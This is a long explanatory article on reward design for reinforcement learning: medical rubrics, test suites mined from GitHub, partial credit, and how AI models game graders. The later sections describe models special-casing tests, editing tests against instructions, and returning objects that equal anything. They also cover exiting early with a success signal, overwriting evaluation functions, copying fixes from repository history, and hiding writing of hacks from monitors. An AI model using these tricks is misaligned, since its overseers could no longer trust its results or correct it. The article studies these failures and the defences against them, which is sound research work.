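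Mahmoud and colleagues also repeated their comparison of the trained policy with the untrained model on HealthBench. Judging with and without the physicians' rubric gave the same winner in 58.5% of cases. The winner matched in only 27.8% of cases with the model-written rubrics and their own questions.

Chance alone would produce about 48% agreement on HealthBench and 27% on RubricHub, given how often each method favoured each model. So the model-written rubrics were almost no help in predicting which answer the judges would prefer without a rubric, and the physicians' rubrics helped a little.

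This is still not evidence that training on physicians' rubrics would reduce gaming. The policy had trained for hundreds of steps on RubricHub's criteria and none on HealthBench's, and any rubric is likely to look more reliable before a policy starts optimizing for it. A fair comparison would require training a second policy on the physicians' rubrics and checking whether they stayed reliable. The questions also differed, and the policy's HealthBench answers were shorter, at about 3,400 characters compared with 5,800.

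The difference in balance may also come more from format than from expertise. HealthBench lets its rubric writers subtract points, which encourages them to think about faults. Models also write criteria about faults when told to. In the RaR-Medicine rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, Pitfalls carry about 16% of the weight under the researchers' category weights, roughly midway between the other two sets, though many of those Pitfalls concern omissions. A developer who wants more penalties could ask a model for them, but the model might not choose the right faults to penalize, and a physician's experience might matter more for that choice.

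### What experts think of models' criteria

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models write medically false criteria, which experts would be needed to catch. The method has GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 to 30 criteria each, and keeps only those that all three proposed in some form. Two medical experts rated 136 of these consensus criteria and 136 criteria from a single model, for 17 questions, without knowing which were which.

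Both experts considered 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of the single model's. Nearly all the criteria in both sets were medically valid, so the main flaw in the single model's rubrics was irrelevance.

Neither set was written by an expert, so the study doesn't show how physicians' criteria would have fared. Rating a list also doesn't reveal what is missing from it. Requiring three models to agree might even make omissions more common, because it discards useful criteria that only one model thought of. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also cite RubricBench, which reports a substantial gap between experts' rubrics and models', but that gap doesn't measure how much a policy games the rubrics.

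Policies trained on the consensus criteria scored 32.7 on HealthBench-Hard, against 23.6 to 26.0 for policies trained on one model's criteria. The gain over the best single-model result was almost seven points without any expert involvement, whereas the physicians' edits in ClinAlign added 1.7 on the same benchmark. The two studies used different questions and baselines, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. However, the consensus-trained policies' score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell to 45.3, while the policies trained on a single model's criteria stayed above 80.

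Zhu and colleagues then changed the scoring so that an answer gets +1 for each criterion it covers correctly, 0 for each it omits and −1 for each it gets wrong, with all criteria counting equally. In the bicarbonate example, the long answer gets five criteria right, omits one and gets the dose wrong, for a reward of 4/7, or 0.57. The short, safe answer gets three right and omits the rest, for 0.43, so the long answer still gets the higher reward despite recommending an overdose.

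However, ConRub-Med adds two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness. If the judge decides that the answer with the overdose fails both and the safe answer meets both, their rewards become 0.22 and 0.56. The safe answer then gets the higher reward without a physician writing a special rule, as long as the judge recognizes that the overdose is dangerous.

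This scoring raised the HealthBench-Hard score to 36.4. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it also reduced reward hacking, because policies trained with yes/no scoring earned higher training rewards (0.78 to 0.80, against 0.75) but did worse on medical benchmarks. The difference in rewards is weak evidence, because subtracting points for errors can't raise a score and would be expected to lower the training reward even if the answers and verdicts stayed the same. The full method also produced the shortest answers, which is more persuasive because padding is a common form of reward hacking, but they didn't measure the rate of reward hacking either.

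### Why a fixed rubric can go out of date

An expert who writes a rubric before training can only guard against the faults they think of. The policy changes over hundreds of steps, and its later answers may have faults the expert never saw. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that this problem affects both human-written and model-written rubrics.

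One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that also explains how calcium carbonate behaves in acid still gets full marks, although the user didn't ask about that. If extra remarks lose no points and occasionally earn one on other questions, the policy will probably learn to add them.

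The OnlineRubrics method starts with human-written rubrics, including expert rubrics that average 18 criteria per science or mathematics problem. At every training step, it pairs answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. It is instructed to focus on what separates helpful answers from those "gaming the system", and to base each criterion on something in one of the two answers. After eight comparisons and the removal of duplicates, each question has about eight extra criteria.

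Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting this to help. They treat the true quality of an answer as a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric, and show that

$$\lVert g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_{\text{missing}} \rVert_1$$

The left side is the difference between the update the true reward would produce and the update the rubric produces. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters, and the last term is the total weight of the missing criteria. The largest possible error in each update shrinks as the rubric leaves out less.

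The result holds no matter who supplies the missing criteria, so it supports having a thorough expert write the rubric as much as it supports revising rubrics during training. It assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that quality is a weighted sum. The second assumption fails in the bicarbonate example, because no amount of clear arithmetic makes up for a dangerous dose.

OnlineRubrics improved results by up to 8% over fixed human-written rubrics. The tests included held-out questions that the researchers graded using only the original human criteria. This is good evidence that rubrics written by people, including experts, leave room for improvement. The method adds some criteria to prevent gaming and others to reward good qualities that the rubric writers overlooked, so the results don't show how much each kind contributed.

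*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach to train a model that searches the web and writes reports with citations. GPT-4.1 reads all the policy's answers to a question together, along with the material the policy found. It then writes positive criteria, which reward strengths the rubric doesn't yet cover, and negative criteria, which penalize faults the answers share. For example, a negative criterion can discourage the policy from copying its sources word for word, even though copying can raise its citation score.

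To limit the amount of judging, Shao and colleagues discard any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keep those with the widest spread of scores. If every answer copies its sources, for example, they all fail the criterion against copying, so the system removes it. GRPO couldn't have learned from that criterion anyway. The method therefore works best against a trick that is still spreading, and can do little once every answer uses it.

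Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, and its HealthBench score from 38.1 to 52.8. The comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from revising the rubrics and how much would have come from training on fixed ones.

### Checking the highest-scoring answer

A model looking for new faults can also report faults that aren't there. To prevent this, *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a good answer for comparison. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses the rubric to write a reference answer to each question, and two other frontier models check it. During training, a judge compares the reference with the policy's highest-scoring answer, where gaming is most likely.

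For each criterion that the policy's answer met, the judge checks whether the answer fulfilled the criterion's intent, as the reference did, or met it through a trick. If it finds a trick, it rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that vetoes the trick. Otherwise, it finds the most important difference in quality between the two answers and makes the rubric more demanding on that point.

In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script. The rubric checked whether the output was a script, and the policy returned Python code. CARE then added a veto criterion that required a broadcast script and ruled out a programming script. A broadcaster writing the original rubric would probably not have thought to exclude code.

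Li and colleagues tracked a small Qwen model's win rate against GPT-4.1's reference answers for 300 steps. With fixed rubrics, the win rate peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against gaming delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate kept rising, from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in three repeat runs. Over the same period, it also rose from 30% to 69% against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which was not used in training.

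When a model games a rubric, quality usually falls as training continues, so these curves are better evidence of gaming than a single benchmark score. They don't show how many answers gamed the rubric. Because models wrote the fixed rubrics, it isn't clear whether expert-written ones would have started to fail at step 100, later, or not at all.

The reference answer was essential. Two frontier models reviewed the cases in which CARE had reported gaming, and both agreed with 95.2% of its decisions. Without the reference answers, they agreed with only 65.3%. Human reviewers got similar results on a sample. These figures measure false alarms, not how many cases of gaming CARE missed.

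Revising a rubric in response to a false alarm can be worse than leaving it alone. On InfoBench, another test of instruction following, a policy trained on fixed rubrics scored 81.2, while a version of CARE that repaired rubrics without reference answers scored 77.4. OnlineRubrics, which also has no reference answer, scored 79.0, although it beat fixed rubrics on Arena-Hard. This comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, and it used model-written rubrics.

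*RubricArmor* argues that developers should repair faulty rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, since methods such as *Rubric Dropout* leave the faults in place. The two approaches can work together. Developers who repair rubrics beforehand can't anticipate everything a policy will try, but they avoid constant checking, which made each of CARE's training steps about 41% longer.

In OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and CARE, a model writes all the criteria added during training. An expert might be more useful at this stage than before training, because they can see which of the policy's mistakes matter instead of having to predict them. For example, a physician could review the highest-scoring answers every hundred steps and write criteria that target the faults they find. The physician could also write the reference answers that CARE gets from GPT-4.1.

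### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published experiment that trains the same policy on expert-written and model-written rubrics and reports how often it games each. HealthBench would be a good basis for one, because it already has physicians' rubrics. The experiment would need at least five sets of rubrics for the same questions:

| Rubric | What it would help to show |
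|---|---|
| Written by physicians | The effect of full expert authorship |
| Written by a model from the question alone | The baseline |
| The same model's draft, corrected by physicians | The effect of editing |
| Written by a model from a physician's answer | Whether an expert's answer can replace an expert's rubric |
| Written by a model told to match the physicians' number of criteria and weight on faults | Whether format explains the physicians' results |

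The comparison would have to use the same policy, judge and combining rule throughout, and the judge would have to grade every criterion. Each run should last several hundred steps, since many of the failures described so far appeared only after the first hundred. Running the comparison once with a weak judge and once with a strong one would show whether an expert's wording helps more when the judge is weak.

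Measuring gaming fairly would be harder. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate and the simpler measure of over-crediting in *Rubric Dropout* both depend on the rubric as well as the policy. A rubric full of easy criteria would produce a low rate under either measure, because the policy could meet the criteria honestly and still write a poor answer. The HealthBench score wouldn't be a fair comparison either, because it would favour the policy trained on physicians' rubrics.

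Physicians would therefore also need to compare each trained policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. Distinguishing a win rate of 40% from one of 50% takes roughly 400 questions per policy. Physicians disagree so often that three would need to judge each question, so five policies would require 6,000 judgements. At five minutes each, these would take 500 hours, less than the physicians spent on ClinAlign.

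The amount of computing required is manageable too. Each main run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half. Testing five rubrics with each of two judges, three times, would take 30 such runs, or about 17,000 GPU-hours. DR Tulu's final training run alone took 27,000 GPU-hours.

An easier first test would be to run CARE's detector on policies trained with fixed rubrics, some written by physicians and some by models, and count how often it finds a policy gaming its rubric. The detector would miss some cases and would need reference answers that favoured neither physicians nor models, but it would give a gaming rate for each type of rubric.

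## From a test suite to a training reward

A test suite needs no judge because a computer runs the submitted code and checks the results, so a policy can't earn credit by sounding as though it had met a requirement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that neural reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, so DeepSeek avoided them for reasoning tasks. For competition programming, it ran the policy's code against predefined test cases instead.

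But tests check only the cases someone thought to include. How much they miss depends on who wrote them and why, and both differ between short programming problems and changes to existing software.

### Single functions and competition problems

The simplest coding task consists of a problem statement and some tests. A test may be an assertion, which calls a function and checks what it returns, or an input paired with the output the program should print. The training software takes the program from the policy's answer and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. The usual reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

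Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list with an odd number of entries, meaning the middle value once the list is in order. The three tests expect 4 for the list [4], 2 for [1, 2, 3] and 5 for [2, 5, 5, 8, 9]. One answer is this program:

```python
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The program returns the middle entry without sorting the list first. All three test lists happen to be in order already, so it passes. Given [9, 1, 5], it would return 1 instead of the median, 5.

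Suppose that a group of eight answers contains this program, one correct program and six that fail. The advantages are again about +1.73 for each passing program and −0.58 for each failure. Because both passing programs get the same advantage, the update makes the program that forgets to sort more likely as well as the correct one. The faulty program would fail a fourth test on [9, 1, 5], so with that test it would get −0.38 and the correct program would get +2.65.

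The faulty program contains an honest mistake, but a program that recognized the three lists and returned stored answers would earn the same reward.

People wrote the tests in some well-known small collections. Crowd workers with basic Python skills wrote the short exercises in MBPP, typically with three assertions each, and OpenAI's researchers wrote those in HumanEval. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider manual curation by experts the most accurate way to make tests, but far too expensive for large training sets.

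Programming contests have tougher tests, because problem setters expect plausible programs that are wrong or too slow. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so with 100,000 nodes the program needs roughly a million steps. If the tree is a single long chain, it needs about five billion. A problem setter would include such a chain, which random generation would almost never produce.

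Most of these tests are private. DeepSeek had 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, but not the original tests. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generate test inputs. It then used correct human submissions to remove invalid tests, and selected tests that exposed faults in incorrect submissions.

He, Choi and colleagues used a similar method to build HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems. A model writes generators for ordinary inputs and for inputs aimed at particular flawed approaches, such as brute force. Up to eight human-written solutions then run on these inputs. If two solutions give the same output on more than 90% of them, the tests use those solutions' outputs as the expected answers. This is close to an expert-grounded rubric, since a model chooses what to check and people's solutions supply the right answers.

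### Mining tasks from real projects

For larger tasks, most developers follow a method that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced for a benchmark. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and maintain code, users report bugs or request features in "issues". A programmer who has a solution submits it as a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

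Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They separated the new tests from the rest of the change, which became the gold patch, or reference fix. They then ran the tests on the old code with and without the gold patch. They required each task to have at least one test that failed without the patch and passed with it, which left 2,294 tasks.

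Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check whether the policy has solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests succeed both before and after the fix, so they check whether the policy has broken anything else. If the maintainers of a statistics library fixed the faulty median function and added a test on [9, 1, 5], that test would be fail-to-pass and the three old ones would be pass-to-pass.

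The policy receives the issue and the old code, and edits the project. Under the official SWE-bench rule, which *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes, a single failure of either kind means that the issue is unsolved. As a training reward, this is

$$r = \prod_{t \in F} s_t \times \prod_{t \in P} s_t$$

where $F$ is the set of fail-to-pass tests, $P$ is the set of pass-to-pass tests, and $s_t$ is 1 if test $t$ passes and 0 if not. The rule is as strict as ProRubric's rule for a group of criteria.

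### Larger training sets

Few pull requests make usable tasks. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran 102,582 pairs of project versions, one from before a merged change and one from after, and kept 2,308 pairs. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with about 580,000 candidates and obtained 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. It ran each project's full test suite before and after the fix, and repeated the runs three times to remove tasks with inconsistent results. It also released more than 120,000 further tasks without ready-made environments.

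In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) reversed the procedure by taking working projects and breaking them. They had a model rewrite functions or undo old pull requests, and used ordinary software to make small changes such as swapping an operator. If a change broke at least one of the tests the maintainers had already written, it became a task, and a model wrote the issue text. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects and took about $1,360 and 20 hours of one researcher's time.

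In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew on commits (individual code changes), which are far more numerous than pull requests linked to issues. They used the tests that came with a commit, or had a model write tests if there were none.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the largest set, with 807,693 tasks, in *SWE-Universe*. They started with 33.3 million pull requests and narrowed them to about a million candidates. For each task, a model writes a script that runs the project's tests or, when those are hard to run, new tests that the model writes itself. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

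Models also gamed that requirement by writing scripts that search the source files for the text of the fix, which distinguishes the two versions without running either. Chen and colleagues use another model check to reject such scripts while the tasks are being built. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that told the versions apart 85.0% of the time, but only 77.8% of the time without such a shortcut, so about one in twelve of its apparent successes relied on one.

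| Training set | Tasks | Who wrote the tests |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Project developers, or a model where a commit had no tests |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Project developers, before the bug existed |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | Project developers |
| SWE-Next | 2,308 | Project developers |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | Project developers or a model |
| HardTests | 26,600 | A model, with expected outputs from human solutions |

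SWE-smith and R2E-Gym initially used their tests to select successful runs by a stronger model, not as reinforcement learning rewards. They then trained smaller models to imitate those runs. Other researchers have since used such tasks for reinforcement learning. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) describes a training pool of 4,578 tasks from R2E-Gym and 2,407 from SWE-Gym, an older set of real issues with expert-validated tests.

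In these sets, hired engineers mostly check tests rather than write them, and even checking is hard to do at scale. Badertdinov and colleagues replaced human checks of each issue with three model judges, all of which must rate the issue clear enough to work from. The Beam Model's developers also checked whether trivial or incomplete solutions could pass, and discarded the tasks where they could (*Technical Report*, 2026).

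Some evidence suggests that human authorship matters little for benchmark scores. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 successful runs from real GitHub issues and another on 400 from their synthetic tasks. The models solved 28.0% and 27.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. But the experiment used imitation, which gives a model little opportunity to discover faults in the tests, and it didn't measure whether the models gamed them.

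### Why maintainers' tests are easy to satisfy

Maintainers know their own software, so their tests are expert-written, but they wrote them for a purpose other than training. A maintainer who adds a test usually has the fix at hand, knows how it works, and wants a warning if a later change breaks it. Other people may also read the code before it is merged. In reinforcement learning, the test alone determines the reward for thousands of programs that the maintainer never saw.

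In the median example, the maintainer knows that the fix is to sort the list, so one test on [9, 1, 5] seems enough. But a policy might return the median of the first, middle and last entries, which passes the new test and all three old ones. On [1, 9, 2, 8, 3], this method returns 2 instead of 3. No sensible maintainer would have written a test for such an odd mistake, but a policy that makes many attempts may well come across it.

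Real tasks can also depend on a single test. In 60% of SWE-bench tasks, only one fail-to-pass test checks whether the policy solved the issue. The median task has 51 other tests to protect existing behaviour, but the broken code already passes those.

The same tests can also be too narrow. The Qwen Team points out in *The Verification Horizon* that what maintainers want may depend on private discussions or project conventions missing from the issue. Some tests even require a spelling mistake from the original fix. A policy that solves the problem in its own way can then fail, for instance by giving a function a different name.

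Unlike other experts, contest setters write tests with clever wrong answers in mind, but their tests are mostly unavailable. Developers therefore train on expert tests that were not designed to resist optimization, or on model-written imitations of contest tests.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

On a hard problem, every answer in a group may fail at least one test. An all-or-nothing reward then gives GRPO no signal. A common remedy is to use the share of tests passed as the reward:

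$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of tests, and $s_k$ is 1 if the program passes test $k$ and 0 if not.

A program that passes more tests isn't always closer to correct. In the median task, a program that returns the average of the list passes two of the three original tests. A program that sorts the list but returns the entry one place past the correct one fails all three, although a tiny correction would fix it. If a group contains four of each, the averaging programs get an advantage of +1 and the nearly correct ones get −1.

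Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards in training runs of 768 updates on about 3,500 problems. The table shows the share of test problems that policies trained with GRPO solved, averaged over two collections:

| Policy | Attempts allowed | All or nothing | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 40.6% | 40.9% |
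| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the main experiment, but the advantage faded. It made rewards more varied, with three or more different values in 77.5% of the groups that had any variation. However, the updates from partly correct programs pulled the policy in different directions and tended to cancel out. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also found that rewarding the raw share of tests passed worked worse than rewarding only the final outcome, but that adjusting partial credit for the difficulty and number of tests improved results.

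Some forms of partial credit invite gaming. In one experiment from *Agnostics* (2025), a program that ran without crashing but printed the wrong output earned 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct program. The policy learned to collect the 0.2, sometimes by submitting a "draft" that ignored the problem and just printed "0". If one answer in eight earns 0.2 and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is +2.65, the same as if it had earned 1.

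Developers have tried to reduce the reward for passing only some tests. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests passed before the first failure, so a solution that first fails halfway through the tests earns 0.25. Zhang, Yan and colleagues give a reward of 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and otherwise a tenth of the share passed.

They aim to protect correct programs from faulty model-written tests. If one bad test out of 200 rejects every correct program in a group, those programs each get a reward of about 0.1 and can still rank above the rest, whereas an all-or-nothing reward would treat them as complete failures. Better tests raised the policy's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, from 65.41 to 67.84, and adding the new reward raised it only slightly further, to 68.39.

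Simple partial credit would be much worse for repository tasks. With one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, a policy that changed nothing would pass 51 of the 52 tests and earn a reward of 0.98.

### What the policy can see and touch

In a competition problem, the policy usually writes only a program. If the prompt includes some of the tests, the policy can tailor the program to those cases. Hidden tests prevent this, but training can still reinforce mistakes they miss. The program also runs inside the sandbox, so it may be able to interfere with the test run, for example by exiting early and signaling success.

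A policy working on a repository has more routes to an undeserved reward. The Qwen Team had an automated reviewer look for suspicious behaviour in training runs by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo:

| What the policy can reach | How it might gain reward | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | Fit the code to those cases | 30.0% |
| Repository history | Find the later fix | 21.1% |
| Software that runs the tests | Make a failed run look successful | 8.3% |
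| Outside information about the fix | Look up how others solved the issue | 7.0% |
| Copies of the solution | Reuse the official patch | 4.3% |
| Test files | Change the expected results | 3.7% |

The reviewer flagged behaviour whether or not the policy earned a reward, so these figures aren't gaming rates. The team had also removed later changes from the history, so many searches there would have found nothing useful. Runs in which the policy searched the history or altered the tests succeeded less often than the 60% average, while runs in which it retrieved a copy of the solution succeeded 72% of the time.

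A policy with access to the command line may find the maintainers' own fix in a project that appears to predate it. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers usually copy a project's entire repository and reset it to the version before the fix. Git, the software that stores the project's history, keeps each version as a separate snapshot, and branches are only labels pointing to snapshots. Resetting the project moves a label but deletes nothing. Labels for other branches may still lead to later versions, and even snapshots with no label stay in storage until Git cleans them up, which by default it does only after a grace period.

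## Code that passes the tests without solving the task

A policy that finds the maintainers' fix in that storage can pass every test without solving the task, and researchers have documented at least half a dozen other ways to do this. Most of their examples come from finished models under evaluation rather than policies in training. A finished model gets no reward for a high score, so *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats a hack in an evaluation as evidence of what was rewarded in training.

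Test writers control only what the tests check, so whether a better-written test would have stopped a hack depends on which part of the grader the hack exploits.

### Using what the grader gives away

Special-casing means recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers, as the program for the median task does with the test lists. Another test would expose the program, but only if the policy couldn't see that test. Otherwise the policy could add the new answer to the program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives a real example from GPT-4.1, whose code looked for an attribute name that appeared in the test, then returned the string the test expected.

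In a milder version, the code does solve part of the problem. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes programs that work through every possibility for small inputs but return a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones, because 0 is usually right. It calls these heuristic solutions and counts them separately from hacks. Adding one large test input with a different answer is enough to catch them.

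Other programs read the expected outputs. If a program can access the file of test cases, it can open it while running and print the listed answer. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast routine for a graphics processor, o3 wrote a program that searched the running process for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned that. The program also switched off the synchronization that the grader needed to measure the running time, so the routine appeared almost infinitely fast. More tests wouldn't have helped, because the grader would have calculated a correct answer for each new input and the program could have taken that too.

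More tests wouldn't stop a policy from copying the official fix out of the repository's history either.

### Changing the tests or their verdict

A policy that can edit the test files can change them so that its code passes, however well the tests are written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, despite an instruction in capital letters not to modify the tests. It reversed an assertion that two objects were different and added a comment explaining why they should be the same.

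A program can also pass a test by changing how its output is compared with the expected value. In Python, an object can define what "equal" means for itself, so a program can return an object that equals everything. GPT-5 wrapped an error code in a class that counted as equal to any string, and o3 returned an array that matched any other array. Test authors can partly prevent this, for example by converting the result to an ordinary number before comparing it. Checking the result's type may not be enough, because o3's array had the right shape and data type. Contest problems whose tests compare printed text are safe from this hack, since printed text can't redefine equality.

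Some programs count how often a test calls them and change their answer on a later call. This is useful mainly when two tests contradict each other, so consistent tests would remove the reason for it.

Another known hack, which Gui lists in *Coding or Cheating?*, is to exit early with a success signal. If the tests run in the same process as the submitted program, the program can end that process before any assertion runs. A grader that checks only the exit signal then records a pass, however good the assertions are.

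Finally, a policy can alter the software that runs the tests. On a set of contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported success, submitted a trivial program for each problem, and printed an accuracy of 100%. Test frameworks also read settings from project files, and these settings can determine which tests run and how the framework reports their results. A policy that can edit those files may be able to turn a failure into a pass without changing the tests.

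Well-written tests therefore help most against special-casing and heuristic solutions, and somewhat against objects that compare equal to everything. For the other hacks, what the policy can read and change matters more than how well the tests are written.

### What developers and evaluators reported

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports how the company tested the model, attributes special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. The model usually tried to write a general solution first and added special cases only after repeated failures, often with a comment saying so. Tests with conflicting requirements made this more likely. User testing missed the problem because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in the training transcripts. Anthropic reduced the problem before release but did not eliminate it.

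In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) quotes excerpts that OpenAI published in March 2025 from its models' reasoning during training. In one, a model plans to make a verification function always return true. Rogero adds that penalizing a model whenever a monitor finds such plans can teach it to stop writing them down while it continues to hack.

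In METR's June 2025 findings, how often o3 hacked depended heavily on the task. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function made it easier for the model to bypass and may have given it the idea. Another possible explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks were harder.

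The model didn't seem to misunderstand the tasks. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics routine followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task, it hacked in 80% of 20 runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

METR thinks it undercounted the hacks. It looked for them by examining suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts, then checked the results by hand. In a trial on an older Claude model, the two methods found five hacks in total, but only two were found by both.

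Later models tried harder to access the grader. Rogero reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80% of runs on an early version of METR's MirrorCode benchmark. In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Hidden tests guard against special-casing only while the model can't see them. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

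The 2026 system cards report some improvement. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary, reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0% and 37.5%. OpenAI says that for GPT-6 Astra it changed its grading during reinforcement learning, among other things. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged seriously misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison covers more than reward hacking and doesn't give the actual rates. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what such results can show.

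### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

Hacking is hard to measure because an honest program and a hack can pass the same tests. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. It uses 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, with tests that Claude Sonnet 4 corrupted in one of two ways.

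The first kind of corruption changes a single expected value. In the median task, the suite might expect 3 for [1, 2, 3], although the description still specifies the median, 2. The second kind keeps the original test and adds a contradictory copy, so the suite requires both 2 and 3. The model is instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if it finds them flawed, so a pass counts as a hack. For the repository tasks, the researchers discarded any corrupted tests that the official fix or the unchanged code could still pass.

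GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the repository tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed value. OpenAI's models used a wide range of hacks, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all their models in this study, so these figures don't describe their current models, but the experiments on the setup are still informative.

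When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the hacking rate fell almost to zero, but honest performance on the original tasks fell too. Honest performance recovered when they gave the models read-only access to the tests. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it did nothing to stop models from special-casing the test inputs or returning objects that compare as equal to everything.

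The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models hacked the tests. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 hacked 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat hardly mattered. The strictest prompt may have worked better because it told the model what to do instead, which was to stop and explain why the tests were wrong. In another experiment that supports this explanation, giving models a way to end a repository task and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

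A pass on an impossible task is clear evidence that the model broke its instructions, but not always that it did something harmful. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the hacks, the model corrects a wrong test, which a user might want. The measure also misses every failed attempt to cheat.

### Three detectors and their mistakes

In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, each in a folder with a file of test cases and a script to run them. The agents could read and change both. Most of the problems have honest solutions, so the researchers needed ways to tell hacks from real solutions. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the submitted code. A person then reviewed anything that one of these detectors flagged.

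| Detector | Honest work it flagged | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 of the 14 submissions that passed only the visible tests | Three heuristic solutions by Claude that passed every test |
| Check for edited files | Correct solutions after which Gemini deleted the test script | Stored answers, which leave the files unchanged |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3 submissions, mostly borderline | 2 hacks, both on a problem with a wrong test |

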